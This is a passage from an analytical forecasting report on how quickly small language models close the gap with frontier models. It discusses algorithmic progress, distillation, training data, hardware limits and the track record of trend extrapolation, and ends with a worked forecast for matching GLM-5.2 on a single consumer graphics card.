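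Models with few parameters may still gain substantially from new methods, because "small" here means trained with little compute. Qwen3-8B, with its 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, over 100 times the 2023 figure. Heavily overtrained small models like this get most of the gains if those depend on compute, but miss out if they depend on the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues increased both together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

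Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the same study to estimate how much efficiency gains would slow if training compute stopped growing. As compute grew from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. At these rates, efficiency would rise 11-fold in two years with growing compute and 3.6-fold with fixed compute. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch to the Transformer, so progress would be slower still without another change of that size. These figures are only illustrative, since the revised study puts the Transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels at 77-fold instead of 91-fold.

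Forethought, a research organisation, also argues that progress could speed up because larger training runs may reveal methods that show no benefit in small experiments. The past is therefore a poor guide to how many such methods remain to be found.

If the largest training runs stopped growing, progress in small models would probably not slow noticeably until the second year. Small models could still learn from existing large ones, and developers could still train them with more compute. Forecasters should watch how much compute the largest new runs use and whether developers report methods whose advantage grows with scale.

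### Why small budgets might catch up anyway

Three members of the same MIT group had earlier argued that diminishing returns favour developers with little money. In their model, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who spends 3.57 times as much every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). The difference in loss after t years is

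ΔL = A × C₀^(−α) × [(1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) − (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt)]

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations, α is 0.155 and A is 1,070. Both terms in the square brackets shrink towards zero. The second shrinks faster at first, which opens a gap, but once it is small the first term closes the gap again.

| Years | Larger developer's compute, relative to the smaller one's | Difference in loss |
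|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (peak) | about 70 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | about 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 |

After ten years the larger developer has a huge advantage in compute, but its advantage in loss is less than half what it was at the peak. Near the peak, however, the gap in loss barely changes for several years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson put the peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, so their argument gives little reason to expect rapid convergence by late 2028. In their data on real models, models at a fixed price came closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, but a comparison by parameter count was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing.

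The calculation also assumes that small budgets benefit from every improvement in methods, which the later experiments cast doubt on. Suppose that the small developer's methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small runs, while the large developer's still improve 2.8-fold. The gap then peaks at 0.36 after 4.2 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. It still closes eventually, but it would grow throughout a two-year forecast.

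A follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that convergence also depends on what people measure. If a score has a maximum and never falls with more compute, the gap must eventually close. For a well-behaved score without a maximum, it closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extraordinarily slow. The length of tasks that a model can complete has no maximum. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the number of steps that a model completes with probability q is about

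n = −ln(q)/ε

If q is 50%, a large model that fails on 1% of steps can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and a small one that fails on 2% can complete tasks of about 35. If both later fail a tenth as often, they can manage about 693 and 347 steps. The difference in task length grows tenfold, even though the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1.

Small models may therefore catch up on short questions while falling further behind on long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues add that frontier models can pull ahead in the short term even on scores that must converge later, and that leading companies may keep their methods secret. With those methods secret, small models would have to learn from the outputs of large models, as many already do.

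### Access to teacher models

Developers of closed models can restrict distillation. Several forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and some show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Tighter limits would hurt developers of small models, but those developers could instead distill large open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

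Switching to open teachers would set small models back only modestly, as long as good open models continue to appear. In Epoch AI's table of its capabilities index, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first closed model above that score, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out 4.4 months earlier, close to the average lag since January. A small model trained only with open teachers would therefore learn from a model about four months behind the best. The loss might be smaller than four months, because the distillation experiments showed that small models can't always imitate a stronger teacher.

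The trend is most vulnerable to a shortage of new open teachers. Only a few companies release models of this size, and any of them could stop. Their models may also have been trained on the outputs of closed models, though outsiders don't know how much. If they were, limits on distillation would slow progress in the open teachers first, and later in the small models trained from them.

The training pauses of 2026 hardly affect forecasts that a small model will match an existing large one, because the teacher already exists. A long pause would start to affect the general pace at which small models improve once they had caught up with the existing teachers, which takes roughly a year at the lags measured so far. A shortage of teachers is therefore unlikely to slow the trend in the first year but could do so in the second. An early sign would be a growing lag between closed and open models,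 or the end of open releases by one or two of the main companies.

### Good training text and the money to use it

Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured came from data. They combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by 3.7. The measured yearly rate for both together amounts to a factor of only about 15 over six years, less than the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

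Gains from selecting better training data could shrink. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and they point out that developers can improve a fixed stock only so much. They suspect careful selection helps small models most, because those models have little capacity to waste.

Long training limits how strictly developers can filter their data, though. If a developer keeps only the best 1% of a 36-trillion-token collection, 360 billion tokens remain, and a run of the original length would have to go through them 100 times. Patel and Han write that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality. A study that Forethought cites found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Developers of small models want both better text and more of it, and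 the web can't supply both indefinitely.

Text written by other models could fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that data shortages would slow AI progress without stopping its acceleration. Gains from selecting web text will probably shrink within two years. Whether that flattens the overall trend depends on how much synthetic text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning can make up for the loss. Testers could detect a slowdown early by comparing successive small, untuned models on unpublished questions. If those scores stall while tuned models continue to improve, pre-training text has become the bottleneck.

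Money is a smaller obstacle. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that a dollar buys 10^17 operations, based on a 2021 source. At that price, the training run for Qwen3-8B would cost about $17 million. If hardware has since improved 1.4-fold a year, as they also assume, the run would cost about $3 million in 2026. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text would cost about $13 million at the 2026 price. These figures exclude failed runs, staff, synthetic text and tuning, but a large company can afford several times as much.

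Alibaba and Google have released many of the strongest small models, so the record depends on the plans of very few firms. Either one could stop releasing them within two years for reasons unrelated to technology, and it is unclear why a company would keep paying for models that it gives away.

### Memory on the device and the shortage of chips

Graphics cards gain memory slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2022 and 32 GB in early 2025. At that pace, memory would grow by less than 30% in two years, so nearly all the progress has to come from smaller models. A forecast for a 32 GB card assumes no new memory, so it doesn't depend on memory growth.

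Longer reasoning is a more serious threat to the trend, because the record of the text takes more memory as it grows. Epoch AI puts this record at about 15 gibibytes for 20,000 tokens, so 40,000 tokens would take about 30, nearly all the memory of an RTX 5090. A small model that has to reason at that length to match a large one may not fit on the card. Developers can probably avoid this limit by using designs that need much less memory per token, but it could constrain other models within two years. Forecasters should therefore record the length of a model's answers and the memory each token takes, as well as its parameter count.

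A chip shortage would give developers more reason to build small models but make them more expensive to train. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's AI hardware can serve grows 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while demand grows about 10-fold. If both rates lasted two years, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 6-fold to 11-fold. Providers can't serve more tokens than the hardware allows, so they would have to raise prices or ration access. That would make models that run at home more attractive, and developers would have more reason to build them. But the shortage would also raise the cost of training small models and generating text with large ones, and chip makers might favour data centres over gaming cards. The shortage looks more likely to limit how many people can buy a suitable card than to stop developers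 from training better small models.

### Have small models kept pace with a faster frontier?

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 points a year on its capabilities index since April 2024, up from about 8 before. Reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning.

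A faster frontier gives small models better teachers sooner, and new methods such as reasoning can spread to them. It also means that the same lag in months leaves small models further behind. In Epoch AI's table, the gap in points has grown:

| End of month | Best small model in the table | Its score | Best model overall | Its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 7.6 |
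| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 131.0 | o1 | 142.7 | 11.6 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 136.8 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 13.2 |
| April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 16.7 |

Small models' progress on this index has hardly sped up. From LLaMA-33B in February 2023 to Gemma 2 27B in June 2024, the best small model's score rose by about 12 points a year. From then until April 2026, it rose by between 12 and 13 points a year. The evidence is thin, because small models' scores have wide uncertainty intervals and Epoch AI has not rated some of the strongest ones, including Qwen3.6-27B. Leaving out strong models makes the latest gap look larger than it is.

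Faster progress at the frontier is therefore a reason to expect a wider gap between small models and the best models of the same date, unless that progress slows. It doesn't justify shortening the estimated halving time for small models.

### Research done by AI models

AI models could speed up the trend by doing research themselves. Work on training data suits them well, because a program can try many selections of text, train a small model on each, and keep the selection that produces the best-scoring model. Patel and Han credit this point to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At 10^17 operations per dollar, even Patel and Han's largest training run cost only about $100 in computing, so an automated researcher could make a thousand such runs for about $100,000.

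But the scale-dependence results are a reason for caution. If the most valuable improvements appear only in large runs, thousands of small experiments will miss them, and may favour choices that stop helping at larger scales. An 8-billion-parameter model trained like Qwen3-8B uses 170,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. Automated researchers would still need large runs to confirm their findings, and would compete with everyone else for scarce chips.

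They would also need checking. Li used a coding agent to run the experiments for his test of rare facts. Outside researchers then found that almost a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, and that the program scored answers differently from the written description. A similar undetected error in a training recipe could waste a multimillion-dollar run.

Even a one-year acceleration or stall would matter. At a steady halving time of 7 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls 11-fold in two years, so a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 9 billion. If automated research doubled the pace in the second year only, the number would fall 35-fold, to about 3 billion. If progress stopped after the first year, it would fall only 3.3-fold, to about 30 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, all three models would fit on a 32 GB card, but only the smallest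 would fit comfortably on a phone.

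## How reliable has extrapolation over one to two years been?

Past forecasts show how far off extrapolations tend to be after one or two years. The longest record is for the costs of other technologies, and there is a much shorter one for AI.

### Forecasts of technology costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. Each series covers 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data before some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened afterwards.

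Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the general form of Moore's law was close behind. Moore's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law says that it falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Adding more explanatory factors to an AI trend carries the same risk.

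Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. For AI, accuracy therefore depends more on whether models improve as steadily as the more predictable technologies did than on whether the forecaster picks exactly the right formula.

Nagy and colleagues also found that a good part of the error was present from the start of a forecast, before it grew with the horizon. They fitted each line to the whole history, so a forecast for the next year could start well above or below the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started each forecast at the latest observation instead, and their short-range forecasts were more accurate on average.

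### Why errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so after a year of unusually fast progress, cost continues from its new, lower level instead of returning to the old trend line.

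To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

1. Future shocks are unknown. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so their sum has variance τK².
2. The drift is only an estimate. As an average of m past changes, it has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies this variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

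Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add up:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Useful data on small language models cover about three years, so m = 3. The last two rows apply this to a forecast such as the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed score. A factor of 2 means the true number would typically lie between half and twice the forecast.

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
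|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/3 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Share of this due to the estimated drift | 25% | 40% |
| Typical error, as a multiple of K | 1.15 | 1.83 |
| Typical error factor if K = 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Typical error factor if K = 0.83 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The K of 0.83 is for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, whose cost halved about every ten months. They found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, so a low K would be surprising for AI. With K at 0.83, a two-year forecast of an 11-fold reduction in parameters (a halving time of 7 months) has a typical range of about 2-fold to 49-fold.

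With 16 years of data instead of three, the two-year figure of 3.33 would fall only to 2.25, because most of the error comes from future shocks. Splitting the same three years into twelve quarters would not improve the estimate of the drift, since the average change depends only on the first and last observations.

However, quarterly data would help in estimating K, since three yearly changes are hardly enough. When K has to be estimated from the same data, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and infinite for m = 3. A 95% interval can still be calculated for m = 3, but if the estimated K is 0.4, it extends by a factor of about 7 in each direction after one year and about 23 after two.

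Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using five yearly changes for each forecast. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, so typical errors should be about 1.4 times those in the table. They attribute the larger errors to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of faster progress than average tends to be followed by another.

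The true errors may be larger still, because Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies partly with hindsight. They began with 66 and left out 13, including nuclear power, that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period. A forecaster in the middle of that period could not have known which ones to leave out.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

Fitting a random walk requires many independent changes, and there are few in AI. The first version of the Densing Law used 29 models, but only those that set a record determined its trend line. Their results are not fully independent either, because developers train on much the same web text, copy each other's methods and distill the same large models.

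The unit of measurement should also stay the same. Farmer and Lafond call changing units a problem throughout technology forecasting and give the example of television sets, which improved so much that an old price and a new one hardly refer to the same product. In AI, tests saturate and new ones replace them, so forecasters have to link old scores to new ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested such links by using older models as judges and reference points to estimate how well newer ones perform on science tasks. For models from early 2026, the mean squared error rose from 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 to 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023.

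Fitting a trend only to record-holders also makes it hard to see how large the shocks are. Costs in Farmer and Lafond's data could rise as well as fall, but in a series of records a bad year appears only as a flat stretch. An estimate of K from records will therefore probably be too low, making the forecast range too narrow.

### AI forecasts a few months ahead

Most checks of AI forecasts against later data cover only a few months. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate, for each of six tests, the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve of this score against compute to models from one period, then checked it against models from the following three months. They did this for three successive pairs of periods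 up to March 2025.

On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a two-point error can mean that 4% of newer models exceed the curve instead of 2%, which is twice as many as expected. Forecasts about small models depend on the few models that exceed it. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept rising from one period to the next, so a fit to old data underestimated new models.

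In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting the best models' scores, using 38 models and the same six tests. The most accurate method extrapolated a composite index of general ability over time and then converted it into a score on each test. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for extrapolating each test directly. The worst method, which predicted user ratings from training compute and then scores from those ratings, had a typical error of 19.7 points. A composite index therefore seems a better basis for a forecast than any single test, although some of the forecasts covered only two months.

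For longer horizons, Pimpale and colleagues gave wide ranges. In February 2025 they expected the best system to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected AI to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### What a forecast made in June 2024 would have got right

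Epoch AI publishes dated scores for its capabilities index, the ECI, which allow longer tests. Suppose a forecaster in June 2024 had drawn a straight line for small models from LLaMA-33B (February 2023) to Gemma 2 27B (June 2024). That line would have risen 11.7 points a year. A line for the best models of any size, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), would have risen 3.0 points a year.

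The table compares these forecasts with the best scores that Epoch AI lists for each date. Some forecasters assume that the last observed lag will continue instead of using a trend, and the table includes that rule too. GPT-4 was the first model to score at least as high as Gemma 2 27B, which came out 15 months later.

| Forecast made in June 2024 | For June 2025 | Actual | For June 2026 | Actual |
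|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, from their own trend | 134.1 | 134.2 | 145.8 | 145.0 |
| Small models, from a 15-month lag | 126.5 | 134.2 | 132.2 | 145.0 |
| Best models of any size, from their trend | 133.0 | 147.5 | 136.0 | 162.5 |

The trend for small models held almost exactly, but the forecast for the best models was 14.5 points too low after one year and 26.5 points too low after two. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, three months after the forecast, and the best scores then began to rise much faster. If that forecast had used the 8 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the longer period before April 2024, it would still have been 16.5 points too low after two years.

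In June 2024, the small-model forecast would have seemed the less believable of the two. The two trend lines implied that small models would overtake the best models of any size in the spring of 2025, which is impossible. A careful forecaster would probably have lowered the small-model forecast to resolve the conflict, but it was the forecast for the best models that was far too low.

The near-perfect result for small models was partly luck. Epoch AI's 90% interval for LLaMA-33B runs from 98 to 112, and starting from those two values would have given two-year forecasts of 139 and 158. Accuracy also depends on the forecast date. In December 2024, when Microsoft's Phi-4 had just set a record for small models, the same method would have predicted 144.5 for December 2025. The best small model in the table at that date had 136.8, so the forecast was about seven months ahead of actual progress.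 Some of that error may be because Epoch AI has not rated some strong small models from 2025. Epoch AI also calculated all these scores later, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time.

For the best models, extrapolation worked much better from 2025 onwards. Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the ECI, 0.55 units correspond to about 13 points. Adding one year of progress to GPT-5's score of 150 gives 163 for August 2026, with a range of 161 to 166. The best score in Epoch AI's table by early August 2026 was 162.5. Ho and colleagues wrote their paper around October 2025, so the first two months of that year were not a forecast.

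They also extrapolated three years ahead, to October 2028, but called that forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend. Their interval for the slope covers uncertainty about the past rate of progress, not the chance that the rate will change, so it would not have allowed for a change like the one in 2024.

### Is it safer to assume the last observed lag?

The lag rule did worse than the small-model trend in this test because the lag changes. Gemma 2 27B was 15 months behind on the ECI. Phi-4 was only 3 months behind in December 2024, Mistral's Magistral Small was 9 months behind in June 2025, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 12 months behind in April 2026. The best models improve in jumps, so the lag is long just before a small model catches up with a jump and short just afterwards. The average lag over many models is safer to use than the latest lag. For example, Epoch AI's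 average lags for models that run on gaming cards correctly predicted when small models would match GPT-5 on another index.

A lag rule also can forecast only as far ahead as the lag. Beyond that, the forecaster first has to predict the performance of large models. The lag forecast for June 2026 in the table is so poor because it needed the best score of March 2025, which the old trend put at 132, while the actual figure was 143.

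A July 2026 post on the blog solresol shows how much the rule depends on how people measure the lag. It estimates 4 to 8 months from frontier models to open-weight models and another 10 to 20 months from there to gaming cards, or 14 to 28 months in all. As one example, it says that Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is certainly better than GPT-4o, from May 2024. Those releases are almost 23 months apart, but on the ECI another small model, Phi-4, had already passed GPT-4o after 7 months. The blogger admits to having been consistently too conservative in the past.

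The simplest rule is to assume that nothing will change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested this rule on a related problem, predicting how well 19 open models would do on newer questions, such as those about more recent scientific papers. Assuming each model would repeat its latest score, rather than the average of all its past scores, reduced the average error by about a third with yearly data and a fifth with monthly data. With monthly data, methods that followed the trend did better still.

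Their models stayed fixed while the questions changed, so this is only an analogy to progress from one model to the next. The analogy supports starting from the latest observation and adding a trend, as Farmer and Lafond do. For small models the trend is essential, because a forecast made in June 2024 that assumed no change would have been 12 points too low after one year and 23 points too low after two.

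### How well did experts do?

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, in which 421 people predicted AI progress for the coming year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much attention the public would give AI. The same organisation says respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

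Individual forecasts were less accurate than the combined one. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too pessimistic about revenue. Another, looking back shortly before the end of the year, thought he had overestimated SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath but underestimated Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of these errors.

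Other experts have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Respondents to the 2025 survey may have followed AI benchmarks more closely than the institute's panel. They also had a timing advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open.

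Expert surveys can also be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, reported experts' answers about slow, moderate and rapid progress as the probability of each scenario, but the experts had judged which scenario would come closest to reality. After a reader objected, the institute agreed to correct this.

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI progress accelerating as AI systems automate more of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that the forecast quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. At that rate, progress expected within 12 months would take about 18, and progress expected within two years would take just over three.

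The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than the scenario's date of June. One of the calculations gives a pace from 0.66 to 1.04, depending on which of the project's models supplies the prediction. The estimated boost that AI gives to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the project had revised its estimate of how large the boost already was in early 2025. A forecaster can therefore get the trend right and still miss a target by misjudging the starting point.

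This evidence doesn't show whether experts or trend lines forecast better, because the two were rarely applied to the same questions. Experts can react to news that isn't yet reflected in a trend line, such as the announcement of a new training method. The advantage of a trend line is that anyone can check it against later data without knowing who made it.

### Was the new version of the Densing Law a test of the old one?

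The Densing Law's doubling time changed little, from 3.3 months in the first version to 3.5 in the later one, but this is weak confirmation because the two fits share most of their data. Both start in February 2023, and only the last seven of the later fit's 26 months are new.

The new figure could have moved only a little. Even if density had stopped rising in September 2024, a line through all 26 months would still have given a doubling time of about 4 to 4.5 months. The difference between 3.3 and 3.5 months is therefore a fifth or more of the change that a complete stop would have caused.

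A proper test would keep the first line fixed and compare it only with newer models. That line predicts a 4.4-fold rise in density over the seven new months. The two published doubling times together imply a rise of only about 3.2-fold, which could reflect a moderate slowdown or chance.

The first line is now old enough for a two-year test, but its five benchmarks are too easy for one. The highest density in September 2024 was about 3. With a doubling time of 3.3 months, it would reach about 465 by September 2026, so a model with 27 billion parameters would have to score as well as a reference model with more than 12 trillion. Scores that high would lie on the flat part of the curve, where density estimates are unreliable. Testers would need harder benchmarks and new reference models, so the result would no longer be a clean test of the original line.

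### How much weight for one year, and how much for two?

Over one year, extrapolation has been useful for small models. In the two one-year tests with Epoch AI's scores, the small-model trend was almost exactly right once and about seven months too early once. The average lag also passed its test with GPT-5. A one-year forecast of scores on a composite index deserves real weight if it includes a margin of error of at least half a year in either direction. The random-walk calculation, after allowing for autocorrelation, suggests that forecasts of the number of parameters needed for a fixed score are typically off by a factor of about 2 to 4.

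There is far less evidence for the reliability of two-year forecasts. The small-model trend from June 2024 passed its two-year test, although its starting score was uncertain, and the forecast for the best models from the same date failed badly. Few other two-year tests are possible yet, because the data cover only about three and a half years and any two-year periods within them overlap. Forecasts of the number of parameters are typically off by a factor of roughly 3 to 9 after two years. With an error factor of 9, a forecast of an 11-fold reduction could mean anything from almost no reduction to close to 100-fold.

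## How would one forecast a small model's abilities one to two years ahead?

A forecast of this kind has to include a large model, a device, a date and a test. Osman gave the first three: GLM-5.2, one RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory, and roughly 18 months. If the 18 months begin at the start of July 2026, just after his talk began circulating, his deadline is the end of 2027. The example below estimates the chance of a match by mid-2027, by the end of 2027 and by mid-2028.

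### Osman's case for late 2027

Osman relies mainly on the Densing Law's halving time of 3.5 months. Near the end of his talk he gives a more exact figure of 17 months. Halving every 3.5 months for 17 months would shrink 744 billion parameters 29-fold to about 26 billion, which would fit on the card. This calculation holds if the rate applies to the parameters GLM-5.2 stores. Osman leaves this open, saying only "that's a different story" about dense and active parameters.

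He also draws on his own use of local models. He says none of them worked properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, until late July 2025. The first that did, GLM-4.5 Air, needed at least four RTX 3090 cards (96 GB of memory in total). Qwen models from February and April 2026 do better on one such card. That fourfold reduction in memory over seven to nine months is a halving every 3.5 to 4.5 months, close to the rate he uses.

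He also cites his December 2025 prediction that a single RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 GB, would run the equivalent of Claude Opus 4.5, which he says came true by March. He names no test to support this, and it is doubtful for long tasks. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, even GLM-5.2 was only about level with Opus 4.5 in the summer. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* reports index scores of 53 for GLM-5.2 and 33 for Qwen3.5 122B A10B, a February model that fits on the RTX PRO 6000.

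### What counts as a match

To count as a match here, a model must have downloadable parameters, run entirely on one RTX 5090 at about 4 bits per parameter, and reach at least 95% of GLM-5.2's score on the same version of the same test. Demanding an equal score would leave the result to chance, since on 400 questions a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. Each ability needs its own test:

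- **General reasoning:** the average of several sets of unpublished problems in mathematics, science and programming.
- **Rare facts:** Li's test of obscure facts, without search. GLM-5.2 answers 72% of the questions correctly.
- **Long agent tasks:** a private test such as AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as an evaluation of long-horizon knowledge work.

Long tasks belong on the list because GLM-5.2 is designed for them. In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its developer describes it as a flagship model for such work and says it can handle a million tokens of text.

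Public indexes are moving in the same direction. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated and gave more weight to private questions to make it harder to game. Artificial Analysis announced that the next version added a private test of business automation. According to Sebastian Raschka, AA-Briefcase alone makes up 15% of the total in version 5.0.

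### From 32 GB to a number of parameters

In practice, a 4-bit model takes up more than half a byte per parameter, because developers keep some parts at higher precision. Tekur reports in *The Model Interface Edge Weekly* that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has 30 billion parameters and takes up 18 GB in a 4-bit format. That is 0.6 bytes per parameter, and it leaves 14 GB of the card's memory for the record of the text.

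In the typical design Epoch AI assumed, 14 GB holds a record of about 17,000 tokens. Current small models write far more than that. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8 27B takes 28.8 minutes per task on version 5.0.2 of the index, at 64 tokens a second, which comes to about 110,000 tokens. An agent can discard old reasoning as it goes, so it doesn't have to hold all of these tokens at once. Holding them all in 14 GB would require a design that uses about a sixth as much memory per token.

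A limit of 30 billion parameters is therefore a reasonable middle value, though it could be 40 billion for short texts and 25 billion for long ones.

### The shrinkage needed

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters according to its developer, and 753 billion according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted those in the published files. The difference is too small to matter here. Shrinking the model from 744 billion parameters to 30 billion would be a 25-fold reduction, or 4.6 halvings. The table shows how much it would shrink under three different halving times.

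| Halving time | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | Time to reach 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11-fold, to 69 billion | 35-fold, to 21 billion | 116-fold, to 6 billion | 16 months |
| 5 months | 5-fold, to 141 billion | 12-fold, to 61 billion | 28-fold, to 27 billion | 23 months |
| 7 months | 3-fold, to 227 billion | 6-fold, to 125 billion | 11-fold, to 69 billion | 32 months |

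Osman's deadline requires a halving time of at most 3.9 months, and only the Densing Law's rate is that fast. Five months is a better central value, because the later density data show signs of a slowdown and Alibaba's step from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 implied a halving time of six to nine months.

However, the forecast should probably start from about 200 billion parameters rather than 744 billion. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, and by the Qwen Team's rule of five it is equivalent to a dense model of about 200 billion. Getting from there to a dense model of 30 billion takes a 6.7-fold reduction. With a halving time of 5 months, that takes about 14 months instead of 23, so the 30-billion model would match GLM-5.2 in the late summer of 2027 instead of mid-2028. The rule comes from Alibaba's models and may not hold exactly for GLM-5.2.

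### What the observed lags say

In August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point less than GLM-5.2. If better methods explained the whole difference in size, the model size needed for a given score would have halved more than once every two weeks. No method improves that fast, so GLM-5.2 must have been much larger than its score required when it came out, unless Qwen3.8 27B's score overstates its ability.

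There are signs of both. GLM-5.2 scores 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 at the same size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so GLM-5.1 fell short of what its size allowed, and GLM-5.2 may too. But Qubrid, which sells access to AI models, notes that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 only on its highest reasoning setting. It scored 44 on medium and 35 without reasoning, while its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 38 with reasoning.

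The lag between frontier and small models can be used to forecast a date without parameter counts. GPT-5.4 reached GLM-5.2's level on the index in March 2026. Small models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on public tests, which suggests that one will match that level in October 2026. The near-match in August fits that date well. On unpublished tests the lag is probably 11 to 13 months, which suggests a match between February and April 2027. For general reasoning, a fair central estimate is the end of March 2027, nine months after the talk, with a standard deviation of six months based on how much past lags have varied.

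### Weighing the trend, the lag and a possible break

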